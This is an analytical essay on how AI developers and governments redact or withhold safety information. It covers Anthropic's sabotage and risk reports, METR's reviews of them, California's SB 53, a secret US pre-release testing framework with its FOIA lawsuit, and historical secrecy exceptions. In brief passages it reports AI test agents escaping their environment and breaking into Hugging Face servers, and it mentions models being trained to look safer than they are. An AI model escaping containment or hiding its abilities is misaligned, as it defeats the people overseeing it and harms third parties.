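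In the European Union, the regulator sees more of these documents than the public does. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety frameworks and model reports without the redactions a public version would have. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential to protect trade secrets and public and national security, among other interests.

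| | Takes effect | What the public gets | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework and summaries of each model's risk assessments | Attorney general may sue |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | January 2027 | Safety framework | State can fine developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and code | August 2025 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | AI Office receives the full documents |

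A European official can compare the public summary with the original, which no official in California routinely does. But a European reader has to trust that the official will object if the summary leaves out too much. A reader in California can see where a developer cut text and the reason it gave. Neither system lets an ordinary reader force a developer to restore a passage.

The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by early December 2026, so there are no redactions under either. The best evidence of how a developer redacts comes from reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing before SB 53 took effect.

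### What Anthropic removed and what METR thought of it

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, covers sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for reports that the company's safety policy would require for more capable models. They knew of no comparable document from another developer.

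Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for redacting parts of the pilot report. Some passages would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." The second reason is narrower than the trade-secrets clause in SB 53, which applies regardless of how much the public would gain from disclosure.

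Anthropic showed the full text to a team of its own staff who test its safety arguments, and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It asked both to comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four tests:

- What kinds of information the company removed, and how much.
- Whether the reasons it gave publicly were sound.
- Whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's.
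- Whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that all of this was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and thought publishing it would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it was made, which readers without the original could not have checked.

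METR recommended that Anthropic summarize one group of redactions, which covered the information Anthropic had used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between one model and the next. METR's own conclusions depended partly on that information. In response, Anthropic added a statement to the public version that it had given METR some details about how two models differed and an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. Readers could therefore see what kind of evidence was missing, but the estimate and the details themselves stayed redacted, which METR thought was appropriate.

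Anthropic's next report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* published in February 2026, assessed a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It gave the same two general reasons for redacting. This time, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted five redacted passages, each with a footnote. Anthropic had labeled four as intellectual property and one as public safety.

METR thought the labels were broadly right, with two reservations. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The public-safety passage also concerned the company's operational security, and METR would have preferred a label that mentioned both. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little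 downside.

Anthropic thus used the misuse exception for one passage out of five. This is a tiny sample from one company, but it suggests that people worried about overuse of the misuse exception should watch the commercial exception at least as closely. For example, readers had no way to tell that the passage mislabeled "intellectual property" contained none.

The redactions also did not hide the report's main weaknesses. METR wrote that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions, and in most of its objections it quoted passages that Anthropic had not redacted. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found significant problems with the report's reasoning.

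METR was less independent than a judge reading a withheld record. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before METR published it. In 2026 Anthropic could also veto publication, a power METR hoped to see removed from later reviews. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its check of the February review led METR only to reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may still soften its criticism, consciously or not, though METR's next review gives some reason to think METR did not.

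### Evidence left out without a redaction

In February 2026 Anthropic also published a broader Risk Report covering several kinds of danger. Its table of contents lists one appendix only by the placeholder "[Appendix redacted]," so readers cannot tell even its subject. METR reviewed a different part, on the risk that AI could take over scientific research and speed it up dangerously. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

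METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any important field of research.

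Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have encouraged employees to play down the model's abilities.

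Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely." Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption.

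A review of redactions would have found none of these problems, because there were no redactions to review. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any in this section. It had summarized its survey, internal tests and monitoring results and left the underlying material out of the report, so the public could not have found the survey's poorly designed answer options by looking for blacked-out text. METR saw some of the omitted material, including the survey's questions, but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published it.

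METR had run into the same difficulty in its 2025 review, when it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. Anthropic first answered that a certain kind of training pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report as a result. In 2026 METR asked more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report, and Anthropic's answers resolved some of its concerns and raised others. In one answer, Anthropic said that a set of experiments had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors elsewhere.

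An outside reviewer therefore needs to be able to ask questions as well as read the full text. Even when it could ask questions, METR could not check all of the answers. It had permission to interview employees in 2025 but managed to speak to only one before it finished. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

### Changes to Anthropic's rules in July 2026

Anthropic has since written its approach to redaction into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a public set of safety commitments that it can revise. Version 3.4, dated July 8, 2026, lists four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: complying with the law or with contracts, and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. The policy also allows redactions for other reasons.

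The new list is formally broader than the one in the 2025 report, which gave only two reasons. The additions, legal duties and privacy, are ordinary grounds for withholding, and Anthropic may have applied them from the start. The open-ended wording is a bigger change because it lets the company add reasons later without revising the policy. The list also omits the 2025 condition that the benefit of commercial redactions must outweigh the harm to the public. However, Anthropic promises in the policy to try to minimize redactions, and outside reviewers are still supposed to judge whether the balance is reasonable.

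In the same version, Anthropic tightened its rules on marking redactions. It must now disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief justification, although it warns that this will often be very general. The company says its previous Risk Report already met this standard.

It also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full text. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive it. Now at least 200 must, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information important to the risk assessment is so sensitive that fewer people should have it, especially as the company grows. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but the policy relies on employees to speak up if a public version leaves out too much, and many of them may now not see some of the most important information.

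Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove so much important information that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether to agree with it. Either the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy can decide that a report meets this test, as can the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members.

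METR's May review shows a gap in that test. Anthropic had left out, rather than redacted, details that readers of the public report needed to properly judge the survey it relied on. A report with no redactions could be just as hard to assess. An outside review would not have been mandatory anyway, because Anthropic had concluded that the model was not highly capable.

When the policy does lead to an outside review, the reviewers get better terms than METR accepted. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights, though it can divide the report among several reviewers. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a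 review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval, according to Anthropic (2026).

### The August 2026 report and the missing incident

The Trust did not request a review of the next Risk Report, which Anthropic published on August 14, 2026. Instead, the company gave its own model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model's review took 24 minutes and that Anthropic published the result.

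The model's review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but criticized the full redaction of one incident. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. The review concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence." It also called part of the report more reassuring than the full record supported.

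Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. The redaction comes last in The Next Web's account of the criticisms. The incident stayed out of the published report.

This criticism is hard to weigh. A model reviewing its own developer is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, and the review opened with a note about that conflict of interest. Anthropic may also have had a good reason to withhold the whole incident, such as a duty to a third party. But the criticism went against the company's interest, and Anthropic did not dispute it. If the criticism was correct, Anthropic failed to release the harmless parts of the record, which federal agencies must do under the segregability rule. SB 53 does not state that duty separately, although a court could read it into the word "necessary."

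The rest of the August report is evidence that Anthropic does not simply redact whatever embarrasses it. Anthropic disclosed that filters against biological-weapons misuse had not run on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. It also raised its rating of one category of risk from "very low" in its February report to "low". A company that redacted mainly to protect its reputation would have had an obvious motive to remove both passages.

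The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly found the 186-page report moderately reassuring because Anthropic had volunteered so much bad news, provided that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it." He thought the Trust should request an outside review next time. That seems right, since an independent reviewer could read the missing incident and tell the public whether removing all of it was justified.

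There are too few reports to tell whether Anthropic redacts more than it used to. METR counted five redactions in the February sabotage report, but it described the 2025 redactions without counting them, and no one has published a count for the August report. The reports also differ in length and subject, so even a complete set of counts would not show a trend.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Even less is known about redactions by the other large developers. There is no published count of redactions in the documents that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have issued under SB 53, and no survey of whether these companies mark what they remove or leave it out without notice. All four had published safety frameworks before the law took effect. The law's findings describe such frameworks as an industry practice, but also state that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

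SB 53 makes it easy for developers to leave out information without redacting it. A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, and a report on a new model need only summarize the risk assessments. A developer has to mark and justify its cuts when it redacts a document, but if it writes a general document for the public from the start, it has no cuts to mark.

Suppose a company runs five tests of whether its model could help someone make a weapon, and the fifth has a worrying result. If the company publishes the results but blacks out the fifth, it has to describe the redaction and give a reason. If it instead writes that its tests "did not indicate an unacceptable level of risk," there is no redaction to explain, and readers do not know that the fifth test exists. The law's ban on materially misleading statements might cover the second version, but it exempts statements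 made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

A count of redactions could make the more open company look worse. Anthropic has redactions partly because it publishes long, detailed reports that go well beyond the summaries SB 53 requires. A company that published four pages of general assurances could truthfully say it had redacted nothing.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes a different approach by covering several developers at once. It is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside companies will act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. METR states in the report that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions.

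A statement like this shows readers whether the missing material would change the conclusion, which a label such as "intellectual property" cannot do. It is also hard to misuse, because the reviewer makes it rather than the developer. But it covers only what the four companies chose to show METR for one report. They took part voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require them to do so again. The federal government also examines some models before release, but it has not published the framework it uses.

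## The US government's unpublished rules for testing AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small division of the Commerce Department, tested leading models and, until about June 2026, published reports on them. Readers who doubted a developer's account of its own model could compare it with these reports. On June 10, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told the center to stop publishing. By then the president had also ordered a new process for examining models before release, whose rules the government has refused to disclose.

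### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had pulled an earlier version weeks before, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. The order gave agencies 60 days to write a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models, which it calls covered frontier models. A participating developer gives the government up to 30 days with such a model before anyone else receives it. Selected "trusted partners" then get access before the public.

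The order also called for a classified process of benchmarks, or standard tests, to decide which models are covered, but it did not call for the framework to be classified. That difference is central to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit later filed in a lawsuit to see the framework.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The department had never used that authority to control access to an AI model. At first it restored access to Mythos 5 only for trusted partners, without naming them or explaining how officials had chosen them. It lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit new models to partners that officials had vetted. In July the White House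 announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws, but did not name the companies or publish the terms on which they take part.

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day officials previewed the framework for executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The White House had no plans to show it to anyone else (Forlini 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

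Some details of the framework leaked through people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to the news outlet Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models whose advanced abilities could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define "closed" or "advanced." It exempts models whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs all access to it and restricts access by the company's employees. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. Outsiders therefore know roughly how the process works, but not how officials choose the trusted partners or which law they are relying on.

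### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of the companies involved, the legal authority for the program, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy asked the agencies to release the harmless parts of any record they would not release in full, and to list what they withheld in a Vaughn index. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

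The cyber director's office said it needed more than 20 days because its resources were limited. No agency had produced a record by September 1, when Protect Democracy sued and asked a judge to order an answer by the end of the month. The group argued that the records would soon lose their value because new models were going through the review every few weeks. Congress was also deciding whether to extend the liability protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on.

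The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. This would ordinarily count as a partial release in the annual FOIA statistics.

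On September 15 the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The government answered on October 30 with a letter and index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The cyber director's office wrote them on behalf of all four agencies, which had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

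The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement. But agreeing to narrow a request does not usually stop an agency from claiming exemptions, so the refusal may not have broken any promise, even if it disappointed Protect Democracy.

### What the government withheld and why

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
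|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Parts of the framework could well deserve classification under Exemption 1. A foreign intelligence service would like to know which abilities worry American officials most and how they guard an unreleased model. But a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. That official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the framework afterward. The executive order on classification allows officials to classify a record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision for each document.

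The October letter does not make the classification level clear either. Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security," a phrase that matches none of the classification order's three levels. The wording may just be loose drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask which level applies, who chose it and when.

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law keeps secret the threat indicators (such as the technical traces of an attack) and defensive measures that companies share with the government. This is sensible, because companies might not report their weaknesses if anyone could request the reports. But officials wrote the framework themselves, and procedures for reviewing models seem unlikely to consist entirely of threat data from companies.

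Under Exemption 5, which covers internal memoranda, the letter cites the privileges for deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications. The deliberation privilege protects advice given before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. It fits poorly here because the White House had called the framework finished and had gone over it with private companies. But Forlini described the version the companies saw on August 4 as the current draft, so the government could argue that it had not yet made a decision.

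The presidential privilege is harder to overcome. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit held that it covers entire documents, including final ones. If the government is claiming it for the framework, that would explain why officials found nothing they could release separately. But in 2013 a trial judge in Washington refused to apply the privilege to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. The AI framework has gone even further, to companies outside the government.

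Without that privilege, the claim that none of the seven pages can be released is hard to believe. The framework presumably repeats terms already in the public executive order, such as the 30-day limit. The classification order also requires the author of a classified document to mark which portions are classified, so if officials followed that rule, they already know which portions are unclassified.

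The government has a better case for withholding the draft executive order. The deliberation privilege is meant to protect drafts, and this one includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Officials did not claim that releasing it would be dangerous. But they cited this draft as their record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still does not know which law the government thinks allows either program. FOIA does not require officials to explain, because it only gives people a right to existing records.

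The messages about trusted partners could help an attacker because they name organizations with early access to a model that is good at hacking. Such an organization is an attractive target for theft and may have weaker security than the developer. The government also says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national-security purposes. Customer lists are a standard example of what Exemption 4 protects.

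Those reasons justify removing the names, but they do not obviously justify withholding all 46 pages. Officials could perhaps release the number of partners, the agency that approved them, any standard conditions, and whether any partner was a foreign government. Some of these details might identify a partner if there were very few. The danger also falls once a developer releases the model to everyone, though the customer list could remain commercially sensitive.

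The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, one of the four things Protect Democracy had asked for. The agencies may have no such document, or their search may have missed it.

The government has claimed three exemptions at once for 29 of the 30 records. Judges usually accept a plausible Exemption 1 claim. Even if a judge rejected that claim for the partners' names, the names would probably stay secret as commercial information. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6.

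### Whether a voluntary framework should be public

The administration can argue that the framework is not a rule. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and no company has to submit a model. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes a White House post in which the administration denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models and said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation." If the framework is just an offer, only the companies deciding whether to accept need to read it.

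The risk of refusing weakens that argument. According to an analysis carried by the legal publisher Mondaq, participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national-security grounds. After Anthropic's 90 minutes in June, a company deciding whether to cooperate also knows that the same government can take its models off the market in an afternoon. The June directive does not prove that the government would punish a company for refusing, since it was issued under a separate law and before the framework existed.

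The framework also affects software companies that are not trusted partners. They may have to compete with companies that are, without knowing how to apply or why officials left them out. Protect Democracy adds that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that state legislators are writing AI standards without knowing what the federal ones require. It also worries that political donations could influence which companies receive favorable treatment. It has not shown that this happened, but publishing the selection criteria would make favoritism easier to detect.

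These critics do not oppose testing. Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the government should test frontier models rigorously. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court an article warning that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance.

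FOIA gives the critics some support. It requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies without waiting for a request, and they may not hold an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. Only the companies at the August meeting had notice. The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not a general rule, and that FOIA's exemptions also apply to the duty to publish.

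On balance, the critics seem right about the procedures. Knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how a customer qualifies for early access would hardly help anyone misuse a model. The government has already shared these details with the companies it might most want to hold to account, so the secrecy mainly affects their competitors, Congress and the public.

### Test results

Publishing the test results carries a different risk. A detailed report on how a model broke into a particular kind of system could help someone repeat the attack, and criminals could learn from even a short report which model to try. The benchmarks also need some secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to look safer than it is, or to score just below the threshold for review. Protect Democracy accepted this when it left the benchmarks out of its request.

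But users and researchers lose more when results are secret than when procedures are. Reading the framework would show them that the government tests models, but they need the results to learn whether a model is dangerous. The center's earlier reports show that the government once thought it could publish such findings safely. A summary can describe the kinds of danger tested and how serious they were without giving the steps of an attack, and officials could delay publishing it until the developer had fixed the problem.

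Protect Democracy draws a comparison with an incident in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how this happened and what it planned to change. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. A company and two outside groups therefore described a real attack in detail within about six weeks. This counts against withholding all government tests, though it doesn't show that every test would be safe to publish so soon.

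The administration needed no exemption to stop the center's reports, just as EPA needed none to take its chemical-plant website offline. It would need one only to withhold the reports from someone who requested them under FOIA. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

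Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would struggle to notice if appointees changed findings.

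The arrangement could also make the results harder to obtain. A test report that stays in the Commerce Department is an ordinary agency record, and to withhold it officials would need to show that it was classified or fell under another exemption. If the president's close advisers ask for the findings to help him make a decision, the government might also claim presidential privilege, which does not require showing that disclosure would be dangerous.

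## Why exceptions grew in some cases and not in others

Officials have withheld every page of the AI testing framework, while journal editors have withheld almost nothing in more than twenty years. The table shows who controls each of eight danger exceptions and what happened to each one.

| Exception | Who decides | Who can overrule | Reasons itemized? | Does secrecy expire? | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
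| FOIA Exemption 1 | Agency | Judge, who usually defers | Yes, if someone sues | When the classification does | Scope; weaker reasons accepted |
| FOIA Exemption 2, used for security | Agency | Judge; the Supreme Court ended this use in 2011 | Yes, if someone sues | No | Frequency and scope, then displacement |
| Classification | Authorized officials, and anyone who reuses their secrets | Appeals panel, oversight office, president | By category only | Ordinarily within 25 years, often late | Derivative decisions, partly through a change in counting |
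| Chemical plants' plans | Congress for worst cases, EPA for the rest | Congress; courts in principle | No | No | Scope; weaker reasons accepted |
| Cryptography papers | Author | Nobody | Where the NSA can explain | No fixed date | Very little |
| Biology papers | Editor and authors | Usually nobody | Seldom in public | No fixed date | Very little, though limits on experiments grew |
| AI developers' reports | Developer | California's attorney general, by suing | Yes, under SB 53 | No | Too early to tell |
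| Federal AI testing framework | White House and agencies | Judge | Yes, after a lawsuit | Classified parts should, in time | Too early to tell; all 30 records withheld |

One clear difference between the exceptions that grew and those that stayed small is whether the people deciding what to release wanted to publish. Authors and editors in biology and cryptography did, and hardly anyone withheld papers, while most of the officials in the table had little to gain from publishing. Itemized reasons and expiry dates do not separate the two groups. Papers in biology and cryptography have neither safeguard, and judges came to accept weaker reasons for Exemption 1 claims even though agencies must itemize those claims in court.

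### Punishment, embarrassment and status

*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro 2011), a Brennan Center for Justice study, argues that officials' incentives make overclassification almost inevitable. Officials can lose their careers for releasing a real secret but lose nothing by classifying a harmless document. The Pentagon's Coolidge Committee had made the same complaint in 1956. Presidents have since toughened the penalties on paper. Nixon's order made repeated abuse punishable by reprimand, Carter's added suspension and removal for deliberate overclassification, and the current order also covers negligence. Yet Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying.

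The 1999 law on chemical plants has the same imbalance, since it fines officials who disclose worst-case scenarios but not those who withhold too much. Journal editors face something closer to the opposite, because a rival may publish a sound paper that they refuse.

These incentives better explain why there is so much needless secrecy than why it grows. They barely changed after the Cold War, but the number of secrets created each year changed a great deal. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* put new classification actions at 3.6 million in 1995 and falling. Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) described about 3 million a year as an all-time low. But officials created more than 6.6 million secrets in 1997 and 23 million in 2007, according to Schulhofer. Something other than fear of punishment must have changed those totals, perhaps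 the wars after 2001 or the spread of email.

A second motive for secrecy is avoiding embarrassment. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents on radiation experiments on people if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Erwin Griswold argued in the Supreme Court for stopping the *New York Times* from printing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He later admitted that publication had carried little or no risk, and wrote that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment.

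Goitein and Shapiro also cite the George W. Bush administration's secret warrantless wiretapping program. After the program became public, the administration persuaded Congress to authorize parts of it openly, which suggests that exposure had not ruined it. But the program could have lost some of its value and still been worth running, so this doesn't prove that the secrecy was pointless.

Embarrassment could explain why EPA removed a website that displayed companies' accident records, since those companies wanted it gone. It does not explain why the Navy withheld its explosives maps, which revealed no known scandal, or why the CIA withdrew harmless files from the Archives, which it did to disguise the location of real secrets. Exceptions can therefore grow even when officials have nothing shameful to hide.

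Officials also keep secrets from one another. A general once told an expert on secrecy that he read only documents marked Top Secret, which gives writers who want to be read a reason to use that marking. In *Chairman's Foreword*, his introduction to the commission's 1997 report, Moynihan describes agencies keeping secrets so that they can trade them. From 1948 the Army shared decoded Soviet cables about espionage with the FBI, but the CIA did not learn of the project until 1952, and there is no definitive evidence that anyone told President Truman. The Soviet Union had known about the project since 1948 through a spy. Transparency laws do little about this kind of secrecy, because it begins long before an outsider asks for a record.

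### Vague standards and lenient reviewers

Officials can act on these motives more easily when nobody has defined the harm. Under the classification order, an official should be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, but in 2011 the rules did not require anyone to write the description down. An employee who reused classified information could cite an entire classification guide, which might run to hundreds of pages. Before FOIA passed, Representative John Moss, who led the campaign for it, complained that agencies read the exemptions "very narrowly when we discuss them in committee" and very broadly when they apply them, according to *Troubling Transparency*, a collection of essays on the act.

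Precise wording seems to have helped limit the exceptions. Judges extended the *Crooker* test to cover Medicare guidelines, while the Defense Department had to ask Congress to widen the more specific statute that replaced the test. The 1999 chemical law was also specific, and EPA had to bypass it to withhold more than the worst-case scenarios.

A vague standard gives people room to withhold information, but an exception grows only if they also have a reason to withhold it. The journal editors' standard, that potential harm must outweigh potential benefit, is as vague as any in the table, yet editors have hardly used it.

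The mosaic argument gives agencies the most room to withhold records. David Pozen, now a law professor at Columbia, studied it as a student. He warned in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, that agencies are tempted to use it when their other arguments are weak, because requesters can hardly rebut it. That year a court accepted it as a reason to withhold the CIA's total budget for 1947. The government has also used it outside FOIA, to close deportation hearings after September 11 and, according to *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012), to oppose detainees' petitions for release.

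Pozen thought judges should still give the government some deference but reject unrealistic claims, and he knew of one FOIA case in which a judge had done so. A reporter had asked for statistics on searches that the FBI carried out without immediately telling the target. The government argued that criminals could use the figures to adjust their methods, but the judge examined that prediction independently and ordered the figures released.

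Most judges are less demanding. Kwoka (2024) argues that agencies have little incentive to comply fully with FOIA because courts fail to provide meaningful recourse. This fits Perlin's finding that badly explained Exemption 1 claims usually succeeded. Lenient review explains why the required reasons became weaker, but not how often agencies use the exemption, which has not risen. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Information Act Requests in FY2020* counts 3,263 uses that year, about a fifth fewer than the year before, although the pandemic disrupted agencies' work.

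Reconsidering a decision to classify can reduce secrecy even without an outside judge. Between fiscal years 1996 and 2010, agencies received 75,581 requests from the public to review particular classified records. After the first review of these requests, only 8 percent of the pages stayed entirely classified, according to Goitein and Shapiro. Many of the records were old, so some had probably needed protection when they were classified. The result still suggests that officials release a good deal when they have to reconsider a particular page. They seldom have to. Agencies handled about 4,400 of these requests a year, but they made nearly 77 million classification decisions in 2010 alone.

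Moynihan explains why so few people object. He calls secrecy a form of regulation, because it governs what citizens may know just as other rules govern what they may do. The government publishes its ordinary regulations, so the people they affect can complain, lobby and sue. People affected by a secret usually don't know it exists. His theory also fits the cases where people did fight back. George Davida knew which invention the NSA wanted kept secret, and the government lifted the secrecy order within months. Ron Fouchier knew which paper the Dutch government wanted to control.

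### Shocks and displacement

After the attacks of September 11, the government loosened many limits on secrecy at once. The attorney general reversed the Justice Department's presumption in favor of disclosure the next month, according to Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010). EPA took its chemical-plant plans offline, and Congress extended Sensitive Security Information beyond aviation. Agencies also began to press the mosaic argument more aggressively, according to the abstract of Pozen's student article on the Yale Law Journal's *David E. Pozen* page.

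Disclosure rules loosened in a crisis tend to stay loose, because withholding can continue until somebody makes the effort to stop it. The Supreme Court ended the broad use of Exemption 2 only in 2011, and EPA did not put its plans back online until 2024. But some changes have favored disclosure. Watergate led Congress to strengthen judges' powers over classified records, and the government released a billion pages after the Cold War ended. Pozen and Schudson (2018) note in their introduction to *Troubling Transparency* that most amendments to FOIA since 1966 have tried to make requests easier or more effective.

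A shock alone is also not enough to make an exception grow. The anthrax letters of 2001 frightened journal editors into adopting a danger exception, but they rarely used it. September 11 affected agencies more because many officials already had the power to withhold information and reasons to do so.

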